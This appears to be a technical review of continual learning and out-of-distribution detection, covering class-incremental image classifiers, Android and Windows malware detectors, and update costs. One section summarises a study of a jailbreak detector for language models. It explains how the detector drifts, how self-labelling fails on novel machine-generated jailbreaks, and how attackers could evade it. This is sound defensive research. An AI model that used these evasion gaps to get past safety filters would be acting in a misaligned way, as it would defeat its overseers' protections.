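accuracy forgetting = best earlier accuracy on the group − accuracy after the last update

detection forgetting = AUROC just after the model learned the group − AUROC after the last update

The AUROC here measures how well the model separates that group's inputs from OOD inputs that never become a class. If the AUROC for separating dogs and cats from house numbers falls from 0.90 at first to 0.60 at the end, detection forgetting for that group is 0.30.

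A network can lose detection without losing accuracy because accuracy depends on which logit is largest, while energy-based detection depends on how large the logits are. Suppose a dog's logits are (18, 8) for "dog" and "cat", and later updates lower them to (6, −4). The network still predicts "dog" by a margin of ten, but the energy has risen from −18 to −6, so an image of a house number with an energy of −7 is now rated more familiar than the dog. ElAraby and colleagues saw almost the same thing in a network that learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. The average energy of the first two classes rose from about −18 to −6, while OOD images stayed between −6 and −8. Accuracy on those classes remained high, but AUROC fell by 35 points.

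### Old classes that look foreign

ElAraby and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five groups of two classes, CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten, and ImageNet into a hundred groups of ten. They tested five methods for learning the groups one after another. iCaRL, DER, BiC and WA replay stored images, and BiC and WA also correct the output layer's bias towards new classes. LwF trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, without storing images.

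These are the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over all the updates and over three runs. The last column uses a correction described below.

| Learner | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum softmax | AUROC, energy | AUROC, corrected energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 80.9% | 0.630 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| WA | 80.2% | 0.742 | 0.781 | 0.783 |
| BiC | 77.5% | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.716 |
| DER | 72.7% | 0.690 | 0.612 | 0.693 |
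| LwF | 67.9% | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.732 |

iCaRL and WA are about equally accurate, but their energy scores differ by 12 points of AUROC. LwF is the least accurate and has the second-best energy score. An owner who chose among these learners by accuracy alone would pick iCaRL and get one of the weaker detectors.

To look for a cause, ElAraby and colleagues measured how much each learner's internal features changed during the updates. Learners whose features changed more also lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation between feature change and detection forgetting was only 0.365 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). They conclude that detection forgetting has a different cause. That is plausible, but feature change may still contribute, because the test was small. The p-value implies about eleven learners, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3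 to 0.8.

The evidence for the cause they propose is better. New classes arrive with plenty of training images and get large logits, while those of old classes shrink. ElAraby and colleagues call the difference the confidence gap. Adding the same number to every score wouldn't help, because their order would stay the same. Their correction, TOOD, therefore treats each group of classes separately:

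1. Compute a separate energy for each group, using only its classes' logits, with the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar.
2. Use stored examples to find the average energy that each group gives its own members.
3. Shift each group's energies so that its average matches that of the newest group.
4. Score an input by its highest shifted energy, plus half its lead over the second highest.

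Suppose the old group is dogs and cats, whose members have an average energy of 6, and the new group is ships and trucks, whose members average 16. A dog gets 6 from the old group and 3 from the new one. A fox, which belongs to neither group, gets 4 and 7, so its highest energy is above the dog's. Adding 10 to the old group's energies gives the dog 16 and 3 and the fox 14 and 7, so the dog now scores higher. But the fox's score has doubled from 7 to 14, so the old threshold no longer works.

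The correction involves no training, and 50 to 100 stored images were enough for CIFAR-10. The correction helped DER and BiC most, but DER's corrected score of 0.693 is hardly better than the 0.690 it gets from the maximum softmax probability, which requires nothing extra. For iCaRL, the average gain was only 0.6 points. This is odd, because TOOD recovered most of the loss for an iCaRL network in the example where AUROC fell by 35 points, and that recovery alone should add at least 0.7 points to the average. Either the example was unusually favourable or the correction made detection worse for other classes.

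The correction can make detection worse. In a single run on ImageNet, it raised BiC's AUROC from 0.592 to 0.652 but lowered WA's from 0.701 to 0.657, a change the paper's text calls marginal. An owner should check the correction on held-out examples before adopting it.

### Less room between the classes

Distance-based detectors have a different problem. They detect an OOD input by its distance from every known class, and each new class takes up some of the empty space. In one CIFAR-10 test, the median distance from an OOD image to the nearest ID image fell from 2.20 to 1.59 over the five stages, though the features of old classes had hardly moved. ElAraby and colleagues call this manifold crowding. Applying their correction to distances instead of energies lowered AUROC slightly.

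An experiment on an artificial problem, with 16 clusters of points as the classes, separated the effect of adding outputs from the effect of overlap between classes. When the clusters stayed apart and only the number of outputs grew, the old classes' energies fell behind by about 18 units, and TOOD recovered up to five points of AUROC. When the clusters overlapped, detection fell to chance and TOOD recovered nothing, because correcting the scores can't restore a difference that the features no longer contain.

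Some crowding would happen however the owner trained the model, because a classifier with ten classes has more classes to wrongly assign a fox to than one with two. Detection forgetting therefore includes both the damage done by updating and the effect of having more classes. Separating the two requires comparing the updated model with one that learned all the classes together.

### Which learners and detectors hold up?

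*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images as a classifier learns new classes, covering four methods of learning the classes and 15 detectors. It found that networks become less confident about old classes and often assign OOD images to new classes with high confidence. The paper's proposed remedy, BER, freezes the classifier and trains a second one for detection. BER blends pairs of new-class images to make artificial OOD examples, and blends stored old images with new ones to make more examples of the old classes.

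In tests by ElAraby and colleagues, ten epochs of BER raised iCaRL's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.659 to 0.735, far more than TOOD did. On CIFAR-100, BER lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.581 to 0.577. Each BER figure comes from one run.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of 15 learners and 14 detectors. They split the CIFAR-100 classes into 5, 10 or 20 groups and, after each update, used the classes still to come as OOD inputs. These inputs resemble the ID classes much more than house numbers do. The replay methods could store 2,000 images. A reference model called Cumulative continued training on all the data so far, with no storage limit.

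The AUROCs below are for the maximum softmax probability. They follow from the gains and losses that Gupta and colleagues report for other training methods. Accuracy is the average over all updates.

| Learner | Accuracy, 5 groups | AUROC, 5 groups | Accuracy, 20 groups | AUROC, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 74.6% | 0.741 | 77.1% | 0.744 |
| BiC | 64.0% | 0.680 | 59.4% | 0.627 |
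| iCaRL | 62.9% | 0.677 | 49.7% | 0.561 |
| DynamicER | 61.7% | 0.639 | 58.1% | 0.540 |
| ER-ACE | 59.0% | 0.681 | 55.5% | 0.643 |
| Simple replay | 55.9% | 0.672 | 53.8% | 0.639 |
| LwF | 53.7% | 0.654 | 35.6% | 0.567 |

DynamicER, which enlarges the network for each new group, is the clearest case of a model that keeps its accuracy but loses its ability to detect foreign inputs. With 20 groups instead of 5, its accuracy is less than four points lower, but its AUROC drops from 0.639 to 0.540, close to random guessing. Cumulative, which has all the data, scored 0.74 both times, so the test didn't become harder for it. Simple replay is less accurate than DynamicER, but its AUROC ends up ten points higher.

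Replay generally improved detection more than methods that only restrict how much the network can change, but every learner with limited storage still performed much worse at detection than Cumulative.

Simple scores such as the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit and energy were the most reliable detectors. The Mahalanobis distance did badly with almost every learner. This benchmark stores each class's average features when the class arrives and doesn't recompute them. After later updates, the detector compares features from the current network with averages from an older one, so an ordinary dog may appear far from the stored average for dogs. With iCaRL, however, the Mahalanobis detector did 12 points better than with Cumulative, so the learner and detector need to be tested together.

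The effect of training on outliers also varies by learner. Gupta and colleagues trained several learners with an added penalty that pushes predictions on random images toward uniform. With ten groups, the penalty raised simple replay's AUROC by 6.9 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points. For iCaRL, it lowered AUROC by 7.6 points and accuracy by 32.8 points.

### Do frozen features solve the problem?

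If changing features cause trouble, the owner could use a large pretrained network and never change it. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested this with a frozen vision transformer in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*. Each update trains only the final layer and a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, that steer the network. The method stores no old images. As in the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, the next group of classes serves as the OOD inputs.

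Freezing the network didn't remove the bias against old classes. A threshold that accepted 95% of images from the oldest classes also accepted many more out-of-distribution images than one that accepted 95% of images from the newest. The final layer and the prompts still change, which is enough to make old classes harder to tell from foreign ones.

The choice of final layer made a large difference. These results are for photographs of 200 bird species, which the model learned in 20 groups:

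| Final layer | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 61.7% | 67.9% | 0.796 |
| Nearest class average | 81.4% | 76.4% | 0.763 |
| KAN | 75.2% | 59.7% | 0.819 |
| TA-KAN with guidance | 75.7% | 50.5% | 0.848 |

Choosing the class with the nearest average gave the best accuracy, almost 20 points above the linear layer, but the worst detection of unknown birds.

A KAN layer passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped curves, each responding to a narrow range of values. Training on one range therefore hardly affects the curves for other ranges, which reduces forgetting. TA-KAN, the researchers' own version, uses narrower curves for older classes, so an input must match them more closely to get a high score. The guidance multiplies the maximum softmax probability by a measure of how well the image matches any group the model has learned.

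The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100 in 20 groups, where TA-KAN with guidance had an FPR95 of 43.9%, compared with 45.1% for the ordinary KAN layer.

Storing old images didn't guarantee better detection. MORE, which stores 1,000 images, did worse than TA-KAN on all three image collections. But MORE uses those images as out-of-distribution examples while learning each new group, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary replay. In a separate test on birds, a detector that measured distances to 1,000 stored images, a handful per species, had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.86 for the maximum softmax probability on the same model.

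### Adding a class one example at a time

These methods wait until the owner has a whole group of labelled classes. PLDA, from Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, learns from each new example immediately. It also uses a frozen network, and describes every class by its average features and one measure of spread that all classes share. After deployment it works as follows:

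1. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from the input to each class.
2. Flag the input if it is too far from every established class, or if it belongs to a class that the system is still learning.
3. Ask a person to label each flagged input.
4. If the label is one of the original classes, change nothing. Otherwise, add the input to that class's average.
5. Treat the new class as established once it has had 30 updates.

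The average needs no stored images. If it is μ after n examples and the next example has features z, the new average is

μ ← (nμ + z)/(n + 1)

An update takes less than 15 milliseconds and does not change the other classes. PLDA also avoids the feedback described in the previous section, because only human labels change the model.

Kaymak and colleagues trained PLDA on half the classes of each dataset, then gave it a stream with 50 images of every class. They compared its final accuracy with that of a pretrained network fine-tuned on all the classes together:

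| Dataset | PLDA | Fine-tuned on all classes together |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.3% | 89.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 81.7% | 85.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 89.6% |

The average gap of 1.7 points understates how far PLDA fell behind fine-tuning on the two larger datasets, where it trailed by more than four points. PLDA was more accurate on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning suffered from having 4,500 training images for each original class and only 50 for each new one. On average, PLDA came within 0.3 points of the same statistical method given all the data at once, so learning one example at a time barely reduced its accuracy. Most of the gap comes from not adapting the features. With a smaller pretrained network, the gap on CIFAR-100 was almost ten points.

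PLDA was worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images than at classification, with an average F1 score of 79% for detection. Kaymak and colleagues used labelled OOD images to choose a threshold that made precision and recall similar. PLDA therefore missed roughly a fifth of the images it should have flagged, and roughly a fifth of the images it did flag belonged to classes it had already learned.

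PLDA can't forget a class's average, but it can still get worse at detecting other foreign inputs. While foxes are a new class, PLDA flags anything close to them. Once "fox" is established, PLDA accepts inputs close to the fox average, which may include badgers. With a fixed threshold, each newly established class can only enlarge the region PLDA accepts. Kaymak and colleagues report one F1 score for the whole stream, so we can't tell how much this affected detection.

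### What to test besides accuracy

An overall FPR95 or false-alarm rate isn't enough to catch these failures. If the oldest fifth of the classes receives a fifth of the ID traffic, a threshold that rejects a quarter of those inputs and none of the others still accepts 95% of all ID inputs. The owner should therefore evaluate old and new classes separately, using AUROC, FPR95 and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

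The out-of-distribution test set needs a fixed set of inputs whose categories are never added to the model's classes. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from a change in the test. It also needs inputs that resemble the newest classes, such as badgers after an update that adds foxes, because the update makes the model more likely to accept them as known.

The owner should check the detection scores themselves as well as the amount of forgetting. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, a study of detectors for manufacturing defects, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that one method forgot little partly because it was weak on several products from the start and so had less performance to lose.

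None of these papers shows whether retraining from scratch would protect detection better than an incremental update. Miao and colleagues come closest, showing that four detectors do worse as iCaRL takes more steps, compared with the same detectors given the full training data. But iCaRL keeps only a few old images, so the decline could come from the missing data rather than from reusing the old weights. Chae and colleagues found that a shared defect detector trained on all the real images together beat one trained product by product, but the second detector was trained with generated images in place of the old ones. Kaymak and colleagues measured only accuracy for the models that learned everything together.

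The Cumulative model's results suggest that losing old data matters more for detection than keeping old weights. The model continued from its old weights at every stage, and its AUROC was no lower with 20 groups than with 5. If old weights steadily damaged detection, the extra updates should have lowered the AUROC. Old weights can still reduce accuracy in some conditions, even when all the data remain. A direct test would train a fresh network on the same data as Cumulative and compare their detection class by class.

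## What happened when detectors were updated on real data over months?

In the image tests, a classifier should give a fox no label. A security detector has a different job. Its classes are usually just "malicious" and "harmless". A new kind of attack is foreign to the training data but still belongs in the malicious class, much as a grainy dog still belongs with the dogs, so the detector has to classify it and not reject it. A good detector has a low miss rate (the share of attacks it lets through) at a low false-alarm rate. Many malware tests report the F1 score:

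F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of attacks caught, or one minus the miss rate.

Malware samples and jailbreaks are also dated, so researchers can train a detector on data from one period and test it on the attacks that followed.

### Android malware with a monthly label budget

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, used two collections of apps, one of about 320,000 from 2012 to 2018 and one of about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021. A tenth of the apps in each were malware. The F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. Without updates, the average miss rate over the older collection was 38%.

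In the next experiment, the detector was updated every month. It scored the month's new apps and picked the 50, 100, 200 or 400 that were hardest to classify. Those apps joined the training set with correct labels, and the updated detector was tested on the next month's apps. The labels came from antivirus engines, not analysts, long after most of the apps had appeared.

Their own detector places each app at a point in space and learns from the distances between pairs. For two apps at distance d, with a fixed margin m, the penalty is

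- d, if they belong to the same malware family;
- max(0, d − m), if both are harmless or they come from different malware families;
- max(0, 2m − d), if one is malicious and the other harmless.

With m = 10, two apps that are 8 apart incur no penalty if they come from different malware families, but a penalty of 12 if one is malware and the other is harmless. The aim is to place malware from families absent from the training data near other malware. To choose apps for labelling, the detector treats its prediction for each new app as the label, calculates the penalty against the nearest training apps, and adds the ordinary classification loss. An app it classifies as malicious gets a high total if the nearest training apps are harmless.

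With 200 labels a month, this detector missed 9.4% of malware in the older collection, with a false-alarm rate of 0.48%. The best earlier method, a linear classifier, missed 14.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.86%. Both missed much more malware in the newer collection, 27.7% for this detector and 40.3% for the linear classifier.

Which apps are labelled can matter as much as how many. In June 2014, both detectors missed every app from a ransomware family called Mecor, which accounted for 47% of the malware that got through. The new detector picked some of these apps for labelling, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The linear classifier picked none and did badly for the rest of the year.

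### Did the old weights help?

Chen and colleagues concluded that warm starts work better than cold ones for neural networks that detect malware. Their warm start continues from last month's weights but still trains on all the labelled apps, old and new. The two methods therefore differ in their starting weights, not in their access to old data.

They attribute this to the scarcity of new labels. The 200 new apps make up less than 1% of the training set when added to the 30,500 from the first year. They have little influence at first on a network trained from scratch, but more with a warm start because of the gradient imbalance described earlier. If the average gradient is 0.001 for the old apps and 0.5 for the new ones, the old apps contribute about 30 in total and the new ones 100, or about three quarters of the training signal.

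Ash and Adams blamed the same imbalance for the harm warm starts did to image classifiers. Both explanations could be right. Ash and Adams drew their new images from the same distribution as the old ones, so there was no reason to favour the new images. Next month's malware probably looks more like this month's than like malware from three years ago, so giving new apps some extra weight should help.

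The results support the conclusion only weakly. These are the F1 scores for two networks that Chen and colleagues ran both ways, a plain network and their improved version of CADE. CADE is an earlier system that also learns distances between apps, but it treats two malware families as no more alike than malware and harmless apps.

| Apps | Labels per month | Plain, cold | Plain, warm | CADE, cold | CADE, warm |
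|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 50 | 83.84 | 84.89 | 86.36 | 86.32 |
| 2012–2018 | 100 | 86.03 | 87.95 | 88.40 | 87.22 |
| 2012–2018 | 200 | 86.97 | 88.53 | 89.26 | 89.99 |
| 2012–2018 | 400 | 89.25 | 89.21 | 89.06 | 90.55 |
| 2019–2021 | 50 | 59.50 | 62.81 | 67.18 | 67.45 |
| 2019–2021 | 100 | 65.26 | 64.04 | 61.20 | 70.92 |
| 2019–2021 | 200 | 68.47 | 70.04 | 67.70 | 71.15 |
| 2019–2021 | 400 | 73.70 | 75.52 | 77.89 | 67.99 |

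The warm start does better in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Its average lead is 1.2 points for the plain network and 0.6 for CADE. But the cold start has the largest lead in the table, almost 10 points, for CADE with 400 labels on the newer apps. Scarce labels don't fully explain the warm start's lead, because it doesn't shrink steadily as the number of labels increases.

Some of these differences are probably noise. On the newer apps, cold-started CADE got six points worse when its labels doubled from 50 to 100, and warm-started CADE got three points worse when they doubled from 200 to 400. Adding correct labels shouldn't do that much harm. The scores have no error bars, so it's hard to know how large a difference has to be to be more than noise.

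The warm and cold versions also differ in more than their starting weights. Each network selects the apps to be labelled, so the two versions have different training data after the first month. Chen and colleagues also tuned each version separately, using 50 labels a month. For CADE on the newer apps, the tuned warm version trained for 50 epochs at 1% of the original learning rate. Those settings may have changed the network too little when there were 400 labels, which would explain the one case where the warm version did much worse than the cold one.

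The paper reports its own detector only with a warm start, so those results can't be used to compare warm starts with training from scratch. Overall, the scores suggest that an owner who keeps all the old data loses little by continuing from the old weights and may gain about a point.

Choosing settings by how well the first model performs is a mistake. Chen and colleagues compared two settings of the linear classifier, and the one that did half a point better on the first year's apps did two points worse over the next six months of updates. An owner can avoid this by simulating the updates on past months and choosing the settings that perform best throughout.

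### When labels are scarcer

Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, argue that neither starting from the old model nor starting from scratch is good enough when only a few new labels are available. Their method trains on old and new programs together. A generator turns each program into features, a classifier uses the features to label it, and a discriminator predicts whether the features came from an old program or a new one. Training pushes the generator toward features that improve the classifier's accuracy and reduce the discriminator's. This discourages the generator from using clues that worked only on old malware, such as the traces of a packing tool that is no longer popular.

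One study trained detectors on malware from March to May 2024, added labelled programs from July and tested on August, then repeated the test with labels from August and malware from September. The study's own method did best, followed by another method that aligns old and new features, then warm starts, then cold starts. The study's method did as well with 200 labels a month as a warm start did with 500. Accuracy was still only in the high seventies, about the same as that of a model trained on three quarters of the test month's own malware.

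The poor result for cold starts is weak evidence about the value of old weights, because in most of these tests the cold-started model trained only on the few new labels, while the warm-started one had learned from the old programs first. In an earlier experiment on a standard malware collection, a small network with 20 new labels was 75.9% accurate from a cold start and 91% from a warm one. With 300 labels, the figures were 92.9% and 97.4%. The shrinking gap mainly reflects the value of the old data, which an owner who retrains from scratch would normally keep.

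Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, ran a version of this detector through five monthly updates, ending with a test on data from December 2024. In the months used for updates and tests, 35% to 50% of the malware families had been absent the month before. They gave the detector 500 labels a month because with fewer, the threshold needed for a low false-alarm rate was so close to the maximum score that the detector was unusable. The earlier finding that 200 labels were enough was based on accuracy, which doesn't reveal this problem. The two versions also represent programs differently, so the label counts aren't strictly comparable. Adapting to drift didn't by itself protect the detector against deliberate evasion.

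Old labels can be scarce too. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, tested what happens when people have labelled only a fifth of the early data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for malware each month and averaged it over the later months, where 1 is perfect:

| Detector | Share of early data labelled | Windows programs, 2019–2020 | Android apps, 2019–2021 |
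|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' detector | All | 0.795 | 0.879 |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | 20% | 0.613 | 0.780 |
| SEED | 20% | 0.810 | 0.855 |

Chen and colleagues' detector suffers because it learns from labelled pairs. If only a fifth of the programs have labels, only about 4% of the pairs do. SEED instead matches each unlabelled program with a similar labelled one and trains the network to give both the same prediction. For two predictions p and q, the loss is

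−log(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)

where 1 and 2 stand for the two classes. If the labelled program gets 90% "malicious" and the unlabelled one 60%, the loss is 0.54. It falls to 0.20 if the second rises to 90% as well. This is a mild form of self-labelling, and a bad match would teach the network the wrong answer, so SEED skips programs that have no close match.

SEED updates incrementally, replaying stored labelled examples, and restricts each update to directions that should interfere less with what the network has learned about earlier malware. Amalapuram and colleagues first had people label the new programs furthest from anything known. Most were harmless, and training on them biased the detector towards "harmless". They got better results by splitting the labelling budget between programs close to known malware and programs close to known harmless ones. This goes against the usual advice to label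 the strangest inputs, but many of those will be harmless, because harmless software is varied and makes up most of the traffic.

The best method also depends on the data. A-GEM, an older incremental method with replay, had all the labels and scored 0.938 on the Android apps, well above both detectors in the table, but only 0.670 on the Windows programs.

Correct labels may take time to arrive, because antivirus engines often change their verdicts over weeks or months. SEED therefore has an option to keep new examples out of the replay store for 1, 3 or 11 months. Chen and colleagues gave their detector settled labels immediately. An owner who needs labels within the month will get more wrong ones, and replay would repeat those errors in every later update.

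### A detector that needs fewer updates

Malware authors can easily change what a program's file looks like, but it is harder to change what the program does without defeating its purpose. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a detector that keeps working without retraining. A language model reads reports of what known malware did when run in a sealed test environment and writes rules to detect that behaviour. The system discards any rule that flags a harmless program from the first month, then takes a majority vote of the remaining rules, a direct verdict from the language model and a conventional classifier that examines the file.

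Over the year after training, the conventional classifier averaged an F1 of 0.966 without updates and 0.978 with monthly updates. Trident averaged 0.982 without updates. The conventional classifier's F1 without updates fell from 0.975 to 0.91 by the end of the year, while Trident's was the same as at the start. On these data, better evidence about each program improved average F1 at least as much as a year of monthly updates did.

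One reason for caution is that the language model, Gemini 3, is several years newer than the malware, which dates from 2019 and 2020. The model's training data may have included descriptions of attacks that the rest of the system had no data on yet.

### Jailbreak detection without new labels

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that checks each prompt before the model answers it. They built the detector by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, to separate jailbreaks from benign requests.

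Their data cover ten months of 2023 and contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests. The benign requests came from real chatbot users. Most of the jailbreaks are partly simulated. For each day, a program drew ten of 76 jailbreaks that people had shared on a website, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request. About 900 more came from online forums and similar sources, and the researchers checked these by hand.

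The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month and then left alone rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week, one with correct labels for every prompt and one with self-labelling, where each week's detector labelled the next week's prompts.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false alarms | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false alarms |
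|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly updates, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly updates, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the fixed detector missed about 42 jailbreaks in every thousand and the self-labelling one missed 3. A detector given correct labels for everything did no better. Across ten repeated runs, the uncertainty was about 2 points for the fixed detector and less than 0.1 for the other two, so the improvement from self-labelling is probably real.

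The 0.1% setting would be hard to reproduce in practice. In this dataset, 0.1% of the benign requests is about 20 over the ten months, or less than one a week. An owner would need many weeks of confirmed benign requests to find the right threshold, and each update changes the scores.

The experiment doesn't compare warm and cold starts. Piet and colleagues describe training "a new classifier" each week on all the data collected so far, which suggests a cold start, but they don't state its starting weights. Even a cold start would probably begin from the pretrained Llama model, so the classifier would keep a general knowledge of language that a network with random weights lacks.

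### What self-labelling needed

Self-labelling worked much less well when people had labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%:

| First labelled period | Time between updates | No updates | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | One week | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | One week | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
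| One week | One month | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With human labels, neither the length of the first period nor the interval between updates mattered much. With the detector's own labels, a one-week start lost most of the benefit of updating, and waiting a month between updates removed the rest. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector with a one-week start caught 97.5% with weekly updates and 96.3% with updates every two months, both worse than the 98.0% caught by a detector that never updated. After a full month of labels, the interval seemed less important, since monthly updates did as well as weekly ones on the last month of data.

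Piet and colleagues ran these variations only once, and the fixed detector's results varied by about 2 points between runs, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The steady decline with longer intervals is better evidence than any single figure.

They also tried to save computing by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about. The share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 99.8% with all the data to 97.8% with the most uncertain half or quarter, and to 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth. All three partial versions did slightly worse than not updating the detector.

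Chen and colleagues also chose the inputs their detector found hardest to judge. This helped them because people supplied the labels, and a person's label is most useful where the detector is unsure. Piet and colleagues used the detector's own labels, which are most likely to be wrong on those inputs, and discarding the confident cases removed the labels most likely to be right. They didn't try keeping a random half, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from having less data and how much from the choice of inputs.

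Smaller detectors benefited less from training on their own labels. With human labels, a model a third the size of the full one caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, almost as many as the full-size model. With its own labels it caught 94.6%, only one percentage point more than without updates. Another version kept the large model frozen and trained only a final classification layer. Training on its own labels lowered its detection rate from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. Both detectors could learn the new jailbreaks from correct labels, so the problem was the quality of their own labels.

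### Slow drift and sudden novelty

A detector that trains on its own labels can keep up with gradual change if it still recognises most new attacks when it labels them. Suppose it flags prompts that score above 0.5, familiar jailbreaks score 0.9, and changes in wording lower the score of new ones by 0.1 a week. With weekly updates, new jailbreaks score about 0.8 when the detector labels them, so the labels are correct and training on them brings the score back up. With updates every two months, the score falls to 0.5 after four weeks, and the detector then labels new jailbreaks as benign until the next update, which trains on those mistakes.

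The real change was much slower than this. Even in the final month, the detector that had never been updated caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, so most self-assigned labels would have been right. By contrast, the Android detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. The slower change probably helps explain why self-labelling did so well here, when in the earlier malware studies it often failed or gained much less than correct labels did.

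The way Piet and colleagues built their data also favoured self-labelling. They drew about 3,000 jailbreaks from 76 originals, so each original appears about 40 times on average, with a different request attached. Once the detector has learned an original, many later examples are easy to classify. They also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it. An attacker who did try to evade it could make the prompts change much faster.

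The detector may give a completely new kind of attack a score of 0.1 from the first day. It then labels the attack benign at every update, and training on that label reinforces the error. Piet and colleagues' detector caught 9% of one kind of machine-generated jailbreak that wasn't in the data and 12% of another. If such prompts appeared in traffic, about nine in ten would enter the next training set labeled benign.

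To find attacks like these, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that examines a prompt's effect on a language model instead of its wording. It needs no training, so it can't be trained on its own mistakes. Among the machine-generated prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of the first kind and 79% of the second, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector. On the ordinary data it did worse than the self-labelling detector, catching 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They suggest using it to flag new attacks for analysts, who could then add correctly labelled examples to the first detector's training set.

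## What does each kind of update cost, and how often should it be done?

Piet and colleagues could retrain their jailbreak detector every week partly because its updates needed no new labels. Many updates cost more, since the owner may have to pay for computing, storing old data and labeling new inputs. Someone then has to check the new model before it goes into service and choose its threshold again. Users may also be annoyed if the new model makes mistakes the old one didn't.

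The main cost of an update depends on the model. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, searched through up to 737,600 small malware classifiers without using a graphics processor. For models that small, labels probably cost far more than computing. Training one large version of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text, took 240,000 processor-hours on A100s, or about a month on 400 of them, according to Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) in *TiC-CLIP*.

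### Computing

Suppose an owner starts with 100 units of data and adds one unit a week for a year. A unit-epoch is one pass through one unit. The table uses 40 epochs for retraining and 5 for fine-tuning, as Sricharan and colleagues did.

| Weekly update | Unit-epochs in a year |
|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on all the data, 40 epochs | 263,120 |
| Fine-tune on all the data, 5 epochs | 32,890 |
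| Fine-tune on the new unit and one replayed unit, 5 epochs | 520 |

The first figure is 40 × (101 + 102 + … + 152). Continuing from the old weights cuts the training computation by a factor of eight, and leaving out most of the old data cuts it by a further factor of 63. But the third option replays at most 52 old units in the year, so at least 48 of the original 100 are never replayed.

Garg and colleagues measured the saving on real data. They sorted 12.7 billion pairs of pictures and captions by the date they appeared on the web, then updated CLIP models as each year's data arrived. Continuing from the last model while replaying all the old data worked about as well as training a new model every year, and took 2.7 times less computing. (The paper's abstract gives 2.5.)

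This is the real counterpart of the second row, and the saving is much smaller than eightfold. The saving also depends on the number of updates, because each new model got a computing budget that covered all the years so far, while the continued model got the same budget every year. Monthly updates would therefore probably save more.

### Storage, labels and checks

Keeping a copy of the old model costs almost nothing, as Garg and colleagues point out, but keeping old data can be expensive, and data expiry rules may forbid it.

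Including old training data doesn't always improve an update. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained networks with between 50 and 200 newly labelled inputs, either alone or with the old training data. They compared these training sets, not old and fresh starting weights.

On driving images, where the network predicts a steering angle, adding the old data to the new gave a larger average improvement than the new data alone, 3.7 points compared with 1.7. (One of the paper's summaries puts the difference at 3.06 points, but the paper's figures give 2.06.) That advantage depends on one test, with images altered to fool the network, where the improvements were 28 and 8 points. Without that test, the new data alone gave the larger average improvement, 0.8 points compared with 0.3. On Android apps, the new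 data alone did better by 0.95 points.

The results for newer apps are more worrying, because they show that an owner can pay for labels and computing and end up with a worse model. Zhang and colleagues tested a malware detector on mixtures in which half the apps came from a later year. Its accuracy was about 96% before retraining, and retraining lowered it by 1 to 5 points in every case. When the detector was retrained on new data alone, accuracy fell by about one point with 100 labels and about four with 200. These figures average over many methods of choosing which inputs to label. Several of those methods look for unusual inputs, and accuracy may have fallen because such inputs are a poor guide to the rest.

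Before a new model replaces the old one, someone has to compare them. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues note in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) that tests on stored data are often not enough, so companies run both models on live traffic. People often have to judge the inputs on which the models disagree, so the work grows with the number of disagreements.

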